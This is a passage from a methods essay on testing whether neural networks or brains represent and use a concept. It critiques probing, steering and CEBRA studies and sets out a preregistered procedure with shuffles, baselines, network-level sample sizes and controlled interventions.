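Canonical correlation analysis looks for the best match, so it also finds one in noise. For $p$ and $q$ unrelated variables and $N$ independent samples, the highest correlation is about

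$$\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{N}\left(1-\tfrac{q}{N}\right)}+\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{N}\left(1-\tfrac{p}{N}\right)}$$

With 128 units and 441 pixels, the largest canonical correlation expected by chance between unrelated data is 0.89 for 1,000 samples and 0.32 for 10,000. A correlation above 0.8 is therefore impressive only with many independent paths or a good baseline.

Li and Liu describe their baseline inconsistently. Their text gives correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks, but a figure caption describes strong correlations in the first few modes and a rapid drop after that. Results in the follow-up by Li and colleagues match the caption. Correlations for trained agents stayed above 0.7 in all ten modes, while those for a random network forced to produce the same actions collapsed after three. The first three modes may therefore reflect little more than the match between actions and paths, so only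 the later ones are good evidence of learning.

Li and Liu report in their introduction that perturbing the top dimensions doubled path length and halved the success rate. Their results section gives a different measure, the number of steps the agent typically needed to settle on a successful route.

| Intervention on the agent's activity | Typical steps to settle |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| Inject the activity that goes with the best route | 50 |
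| Inject it, but randomise all except the top dimensions | 50 |
| Inject it, but randomise the top dimensions | 250 |

Control injections of random dimensions, or of dimensions with low correlations, did not help much. Li and colleagues repeated the injection and randomisation tests and got the same result.

The third row is the most persuasive. Randomising most of the activity should make navigation worse, yet the agent still found the route five times as fast as usual. Many things could worsen navigation, but it is hard to see how disruption could supply a good route. The last row is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. They write that performance collapses, but 250 steps is the agent's normal speed. The result shows that the benefit of the injection came through the top dimensions, not that the agent needs them for ordinary navigation. It also fits poorly with the doubled paths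 in the introduction.

### Choosing control directions

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) could predict exactly what their intervention should do. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Using the agent's own later moves as labels, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and which way it would next push a box off it. Probes on the agent's activity did far better than the input baseline, which was probes on the raw board.

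The team then designed levels with a short route, which the agent took by default, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length.

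| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Although the target came from labels, the agent carried out a complete alternative plan, which is strong evidence that it uses these concepts. The control was also useful, because random vectors diverted the agent in roughly 30% of attempts. The standard deviation across the five probes was more than 30 points, so some random vectors must have worked quite often.

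In a larger network, random directions would be a much easier control to beat. The typical cosine between a random direction and any given direction in $d$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.18 for the 32 channels at each Sokoban square and 0.027 for the maze network's 1,400 units. A random push in the maze network therefore has less than 3% of the immediate effect on steering of an equally long push along the output weights. Almost any direction chosen with labels would do better, even one for an unrelated concept. A direction obtained from a different label and scaled to the same length is a harder control to beat.

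Bush and colleagues also saved 50 checkpoints of the agent during early training. The better the probes could decode a checkpoint's plans, the more extra levels it solved when given five steps to compute before moving. This agrees with the interventions, but two abilities that both improve with training will correlate even if neither depends on the other.

In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring patterns of activity both with and without labels. In small recurrent networks, they found patterns by clustering each unit's activity and merging sequences that often occurred together. A trained network had more distinct patterns than an untrained one, and about as many as there were words in its training sequences. When the researchers replaced the network's state with the state for another letter, its next prediction changed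 to match.

For the language model LLaMA-3, the team averaged the activity over occurrences of a word such as "cheese". Implanting the average made the model write about cheese, and setting the same units to zero could make it avoid the word. The team also learned a dictionary of 2,000 patterns in LLaMA-3 without labels, but all the implants used the labelled averages, so there is no causal evidence for the label-free patterns in this larger model. The team did not report implanting random directions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect was specific to the word.

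### Activity outside its normal range

A network's response to activity it would never produce by itself may reveal little about how it normally works. For example, a straight line between two points on a curved manifold leaves the manifold. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a ring, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 22% of the ring's radius from the centre, where there are no weekdays.

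Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight lines with paths along the manifold. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged its layer 28 activity over questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activity from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the output probabilities strayed from a similar curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs.

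| Concept | Deviation along the curve | Deviation along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from each day to the next, while steering along the straight line made it jump between distant days. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the work, reports that the words predicted along the straight line sometimes weren't days. An odd response to a straight-line push is therefore poor evidence about whether the network learned the concept and uses it.

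The team used labels to choose both the endpoints and the curve, and the straight line was the only control path. But they also worked in reverse, searching for activity that would make the outputs follow the output curve, without using the activity curve's location. The resulting paths followed the activity curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. The search was limited to a 32-dimensional space taken from the original fit, which made agreement somewhat easier.

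Copying a complete state from a real moment avoids abnormal activity but makes the test less specific. If we replaced the maze network's whole state in the corridor with one recorded at the same place before a right turn, the agent would almost certainly turn right, because the sensor readings are much the same and the state contains everything else that affects steering. That result wouldn't show which part of the state mattered. Changing the state along a single direction is more specific but more likely to produce an abnormal state. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the change no larger than the distance between states from real laps, and by checking that the altered state is close to states that occur normally.

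### Targets that carry their own assumptions

Evidence from an intervention can also be circular if labels were used to choose the intervention's target. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examined the weekday ring. The labels supply only seven points, and the smooth curve between them comes from the fitting method. If the ring were continuous, a point between two days should represent something in the model, such as a time of day or uncertainty about which day it is.

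When Gupta and colleagues moved along the curve at layer 2, close to the model's input, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed rapidly in between, as if there were seven separate states. The change was smooth only at layer 28, close to the output, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked. Gupta and colleagues suggest that late activity translates fairly directly into word probabilities, so smooth steering there is weak evidence of how the model represents weekdays. They also used natural text ending in a weekday and swapped in the other six days to remove the effect of context. The activity formed seven clusters with gaps between them.

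Their test of clock time has unusually good controls. In sentences that led up to an hour, pushing the activity up to halfway towards the next or previous day moved the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A random push of equal length moved it by less than 0.03 hours. An equally long push along the difference between "late" and "early", minus the part that lay on the ring, moved it by one to two hours in the right direction. The null result for the ring is convincing because the same method, at the same strength, worked with another labelled target.

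The ring still has some basis in the model, because the seven averages lie in calendar order and moving from one to another changes the day. The evidence for separate states is also partly indirect, since it assumes that the model reacts less to small changes when its activity is normal, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge may not always hold. But the case shows that an intervention can confirm that the labelled points matter without confirming the shape the researcher fitted between them.

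In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues used position labels to construct both the activity curve and the "behaviour" they compared it with. They trained a recurrent network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, then averaged the activity of its frame encoder over moments when the car was in similar positions. They fitted the activity curve through these averages. For the network's "behaviour", they computed probabilities over positions from the distance between the current activity and the same averages. The two curves were therefore bound to be related, whatever the network did with position. The predicted frames are better evidence, because the averages did not define them. Steering the activity along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering it in a straight line produced a blurred or misplaced car.

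Searching for a direction by its effect on the output creates a different problem, because the search can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose the activity of unit A in the maze network differs between left-turn and right-turn laps but doesn't affect steering, while unit B affects steering but has the same activity on every lap. A direction that combines the two separates the laps, and pushing the activity along it turns the agent, but the network doesn't use that direction to steer on ordinary laps. Testing each unit separately would reveal this. In a real network, the researcher can check whether the part of the direction that varies on ordinary laps is enough to change the turn.

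For the maze agent, a direction from "left" to "right" should also be compared with directions from arbitrary labels. Labels shifted by half a lap divide the agent's path just as evenly, and the difference between their two averages would probably affect steering too, because activity from different parts of the maze produces different movements. A change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the network uses the concept. If the network uses "left" and "right", pushing the activity towards "right" in the corridor should make the agent turn right at the junction and otherwise drive normally, while an equally long push along the shifted direction should not have this effect.

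## How to run a fair test of whether a concept is present

In a fair test, researchers fix the claim and the settings before seeing any results, and they use the labels as late as possible. The maze network can serve as an example, with two changes. In the original network, training altered only the output weights, so we can reject the claim that the network learned "left" in its internal activity without running a test. Suppose instead that training also adjusts the internal connections, and that the network sometimes gets a brief cue for the next turn at the start of a lap. It follows the cue if there is one and otherwise alternates. All the results for this modified network are invented.

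### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

The label is the next turn. The analysis covers only the shared corridor, because elsewhere the sensor readings can reveal which loop the agent is in.

| Claim about the next turn | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|
| Recoverable | At least one of 99 shuffles does as well as the real labels on held-out laps |
| Organising | The turn explains less than 20% of the variance in corridor activity |
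| Learned | Fewer than 16 of 20 trained networks beat both their raw inputs and an untrained copy |
| Used | Pushing the activity towards "right" produces right turns no more often than an equal push in a control direction |

The 20% is a judgement, and someone else might prefer 10% or 40%. Fixing it before the test prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the result. A failure to recover the turn counts as evidence only if the same settings can recover position along the corridor.

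Bush and colleagues began their study of the Sokoban agent in a similar way. Before training any probes, they listed what planning would require (forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them) and named the two concepts they expected the agent to plan with.

### The steps in order

1. Write down the claim and the result that would count against it.
2. Fix the label, the encoder's size and the length of training on separate data. Here, that means four pilot networks, which then drop out of the study. The main test uses 20 others.
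3. Fit an embedding without labels, and only then colour it by the next turn. In the activity itself, measure how much of the variance the turn explains among moments at the same place in the corridor.
4. Fit an embedding with labels on the first 150 uncued laps of each network, skip one lap and score the next 50. Over the skipped lap, the direct trace of an activation shrinks to 0.2%.
5. Retrain on 99 shuffles, each of which reassigns the labels of whole laps at random.
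6. Repeat step 4 on running averages of the sensor readings and on an untrained copy of each network. The copy has that network's starting weights, rescaled to match the size of the trained ones.
7. Test the encoder and decoder from step 4, without refitting them, on cued laps that break the alternation.
8. Intervene halfway down the corridor on laps that would end in a left turn. Push the activity towards its average at that place on right-turn laps, no further than the usual distance between the two kinds of lap. Compare this with an equally long push in a direction taken from an arbitrary label.

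A single cut between training and test laps is enough here because the network's weights stay fixed. In an animal, slow drift can make late trials differ from early ones. CEBRA's documentation uses an 80/20 cut in its example code, but warns that it may not suit every experiment and suggests a nested time-series split as an alternative.

Suppose the 20 networks give these averages:

| Measure | Trained networks | Untrained copies | Sensor averages |
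|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor variance explained by the next turn | 34% | 11% | 6% |
| Next turn decoded on held-out laps | 96% | 84% | 79% |

Shuffled labels average 50%, and the best of the 99 shuffles reaches 54%. The trained network beats both of its baselines in 18 of 20 cases. On cued laps that repeat a turn, the decoder predicts the next turn correctly 92% of the time, so it isn't just decoding a memory of the last turn. The push makes the agent turn right on 88% of laps, compared with 7% for the control push, and the agent otherwise drives normally. The next turn therefore counts as recoverable, organising, learned and used.

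The shuffled scores need checking too. If they average well above 50%, the shuffle has probably preserved part of the link it was supposed to break. *neuro2voc* (2025), which decodes song syllables from neural activity, trained CEBRA on shuffled syllable labels. The embedding still formed a circle in the order of the song, and a classifier reached 64.2% accuracy. Either the shuffle left labels matched to their original neural activity, or the classifier used something else, such as timing. The 64.2% can't serve as a chance level in either case.

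### Counting networks instead of moments

Each network supplies thousands of corridor moments, but they all come from one set of starting weights and one training run. Treating them as independent observations is pseudoreplication. Lazic's *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010) includes measurements correlated in time in its definition. He found clear cases in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

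*What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) defines the sample size as the number of times an experimenter independently pairs a treatment with the thing treated. For the claim that a network learned the concept, the treatment is training and the thing treated is a network, so the sample size is the number of networks, 20. With more laps, we can measure each network better, but the sample size stays the same.

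Networks that perform equally well can differ greatly in their internal responses. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, and all ten had accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. They compared the distances between the networks' responses to 1,000 images. In the last layer analysed, two networks shared on average only 44% of the variance in those distances. The average positions of the ten image categories agreed much better, at 88%, so most of the disagreement concerned individual images within a category. Networks might therefore represent a concept in much the same way even though their finer geometry varies.

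In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task also reached different internal solutions, though one group of units worked much the same way across runs. But *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes tasks on which different starting weights all lead to effectively the same minimal solution. Even if 20 maze networks agree, then, the result applies to networks trained in this way, and other networks that solve the maze might work differently.

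Repeated fits to one network or one person's brain do not increase the sample size. Glushanina and colleagues tested CEBRA on people left out of training and reported 35 runs, but these covered only seven pairs of people, with five runs each. The average goodness of fit for a pair ranged from −0.17 to 0.74, so the result depends heavily on which pairs took part.

The threshold of 16 networks comes from a coin-toss calculation. If training made no difference, a trained network would beat its untrained copy about half the time, and would beat both baselines no more often than that. The chance of 16 or more successes in 20 would then be at most 0.006, compared with at most 0.021 for 15 or more. With only five networks, success in all five would still give a p-value of 0.031.

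### How many shuffles, and how many labels

For each shuffle, the researcher averages the score over the 20 networks and compares that average with the one for the real labels. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(99 + 1), or 0.01. A single network with a strong link can raise the average, so the researcher should also report each network's score.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain what goes wrong when researchers divide the number of successful shuffles by the total without adding one to each. With 100 shuffles and a threshold of 0.01, the true rate of false alarms is 2/101, almost twice what it should be. The error is worse with many tests. If researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, and no gene has any real effect, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove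 them.

If the observer tests five candidate labels that are all unrelated to the activity, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.05 is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each label needs a p-value of 0.01 or less. With 99 shuffles, a label can meet this threshold only if no shuffle does as well as the real label. With 999 shuffles, up to nine may do as well. Holm's correction is slightly less strict, requiring 0.01 for the smallest of the five p-values, 0.0125 for the next, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The coin-toss test needs the same correction, which raises its threshold from 15 networks to 16.

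Five labels, 20 networks and 99 shuffles require 9,900 fits, which take about three weeks on one processor at three minutes each. Naming one label for the main test in advance and treating the other four as exploratory takes less computation, and the main label then needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The labels still have different maximum losses, so raw losses are not comparable across labels.

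### What each pattern of results supports

Real results will often be mixed.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Real labels beat the shuffles on training laps only | None, because the encoder may have memorised the labels |
| Real labels fail on held-out laps, but position succeeds with the same settings | No evidence that an encoder of this size can recover the turn |
| Labelled structure on held-out laps, with little structure in the label-free fit or the activity | Recoverable |
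| Success on alternating laps, but wrong predictions when the agent repeats a turn | The last turn is recoverable; there is no evidence about the next one |
| Structure with and without labels and in the activity, but raw inputs do equally well | Recoverable and organising, with no evidence of learning |
| Untrained copies do equally well, and the push works | Recoverable and used, with no evidence of learning |
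| Structure in the activity that exceeds both baselines, but the push has no effect | Recoverable, organising and learned, but apparently idle |
| The turn explains little of the variance, but the push works | Recoverable and used, but not organising |
| Clear label-free clusters that do not match the label | Something else organises the activity |
| Every test succeeds | Recoverable, organising, learned and used |

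A verdict of "apparently idle" needs a further check, because the push may have been too weak, or the network may hold a second trace of the turn that the push did not affect. The researcher should show that an equally strong push towards another state, such as a different heading, does change the agent's path.

### How large an encoder to allow

Researchers disagree about whether to restrict the encoder. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the best-performing probe available, however complex. For a concept $z$ and activity $\mathbf{h}$, any probe gives a lower bound on the information:

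$$I(z;\mathbf{h}) \ge H(z) - H_q(z|\mathbf{h})$$

Here $H(z)$ is the entropy of the label and $H_q$ is the probe's average loss on new data, both in bits. If "left" and "right" are equally common and a linear probe has a loss of 0.6 bits, the activity contains at least 0.4 bits about the turn. If a larger probe has a loss of 0.2 bits, the activity contains at least 0.8 bits. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

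Hewitt and Liang took the opposite position in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They used selectivity to choose the size of their probes, and limited their part-of-speech probes to ten hidden dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

Pimentel and colleagues have the better argument if the claim is that a concept is "recoverable", since that claim is about information. But their results show that this claim may tell us little about a network. In just five of eleven languages, the activity of the language model BERT gave a higher estimate for parts of speech than a control that used only each word's identity. For the grammatical relations between words, BERT did better than the control in every language tested, but by no more than 12%.

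The size of the encoder matters more for the claim "learned", because a larger encoder can extract the concept from the inputs by itself. Bush and colleagues saw this in Sokoban. Their smallest probes read one square and had 160 parameters, while those that read a three-by-three patch had 1,440. The larger probes were hardly better on the agent's activity, but they were considerably better on the raw board, which was the baseline. In the maze, the trained network's advantage over its untrained copy might be 25 points with a linear encoder, 12 with CEBRA's default of 32 hidden units and 1 with a very large encoder. All three figures could be correct, so the researcher should choose the sizes in advance and report the advantage at each.

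Tests that intervene on a network also need a limit on how flexible the method can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method that transforms a network's activity, swaps part of it between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, they reached 100% accuracy on a grammatical task with randomly initialised language models that could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler transformations were enough. For step 8, a plain difference between two averages is therefore safer than a direction found by a flexible network.

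### When the label-free fit fails

The workflow in CEBRA's documentation starts with a label-free embedding, so a concept that doesn't appear in that embedding can drop out of the search. This is somewhat reasonable, because an observer can invent any number of labels, and a flexible encoder can separate the data by many of them.

A failed label-free fit should count only against the claim that the turn organises the activity, and only if the distances in the activity also count against it. It is weak evidence about whether the turn is recoverable or used. Simulated networks can also create misleading expectations. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, networks trained on simple memory tasks usually hold a memory as steady activity, while brain recordings show that the activity behind a memory can keep changing.

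If the direction of the difference between left-turn and right-turn laps gradually rotates through a full circle along the corridor, the difference averages to about zero over the whole corridor, even though the two kinds of lap are far apart at every place. Step 3 therefore compares moments at the same place, and the push in step 8 uses averages from that place.

### One brain and one recording

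A researcher with a single brain recording has no untrained copy of the brain and often can't intervene. They can still follow steps 1 to 5, using blocks of trials instead of laps. Trials can then be the unit of replication for a claim about this animal, but a claim about the species requires more animals.

A version of the input baseline is also possible if the experimenter recorded what the animal saw, heard and did. *BRAID* gave CEBRA the measured sensory inputs alongside the neural activity, to make its comparison of methods fair. A researcher can test for a concept the same way, by fitting one embedding to the measured inputs and their recent history, and another to those inputs plus the neural activity. If the second predicts the label better on held-out trials, the neurons carry information about the concept that the measured inputs lack. That information could still come from a sound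 or movement that nobody recorded.

A random recurrent network driven by the measured inputs can partly substitute for an untrained brain. The comparison should use as many of its units as there were recorded neurons. If those units separate the label as well as the neurons do, a generic memory of the inputs is enough to explain the result. If they don't, less can be concluded, because nobody knows how closely the random network resembles a brain that has not learned the task.

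A single recording can support the claims that a concept is recoverable from neural activity and that it organises the activity of the recorded neurons, but it can't establish that the network uses the concept. To show that the concept was learned, the researcher would at least need to record the same neurons before and after the animal learned the task, with a control for drift.

### A published analysis compared with the procedure

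*Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* combined CEBRA with strong interventions. The team recorded two types of neuron, called Sst and Htr2a after genetic markers, in the amygdala of mice as they drank water, ate food or consumed a tasty liquid. They stated in advance what structure they expected if the behaviour contributed to the activity, which covers part of step 1. They report their CEBRA settings but don't report using separate data to choose them.

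The study used hybrid mode, which uses labels, so it had no label-free fit. Its held-out test was weak because the study split the moments at random, apparently after training the encoder on all of them. The study also used embeddings from drinking to predict feeding. This would be good evidence if the encoder had never received feeding labels, but much weaker if each embedding had been trained on labels for its own behaviour.

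The classifier identified when mice were consuming with 85–90% accuracy, compared with 60–75% for shuffled data. This gap may overstate how well the classifier did. If mice spend a share $q$ of the time in one state, a classifier that predicts that state equally often will match shuffled labels $q^2+(1-q)^2$ of the time. Shuffled scores of 60–75% correspond to a $q$ of 72–85%, which is also the accuracy of always guessing the more common state. Balanced accuracy would have avoided this problem by giving both states equal weight.

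The sample size is also doubtful. The statistical tests list 25 comparisons for Htr2a neurons and 36 for Sst neurons, but other analyses of these recordings list five and nine mice. The comparisons may be pairs of mice, and pairs that share a mouse are not independent. The team reported p-values below 0.0001, but with one value per mouse, the same test could not have given a p-value below about 0.06 for five mice or 0.004 for nine.

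The study is strongest on step 8. Activating either type of neuron with light made mice drink more, and inhibiting either type made thirsty mice drink less. Activating the Htr2a neurons also increased feeding, but activating the Sst neurons had no significant effect on feeding, even though the classifier had decoded feeding from their activity. The light probably worked, since the same method had changed drinking. Feeding therefore seems to be decodable from the Sst neurons without being driven by them. However, the light drove all the neurons of one type together and did not move their activity along any direction in the embedding. The experiment showed that these cells can drive drinking, but left open whether the pattern that CEBRA found does so.
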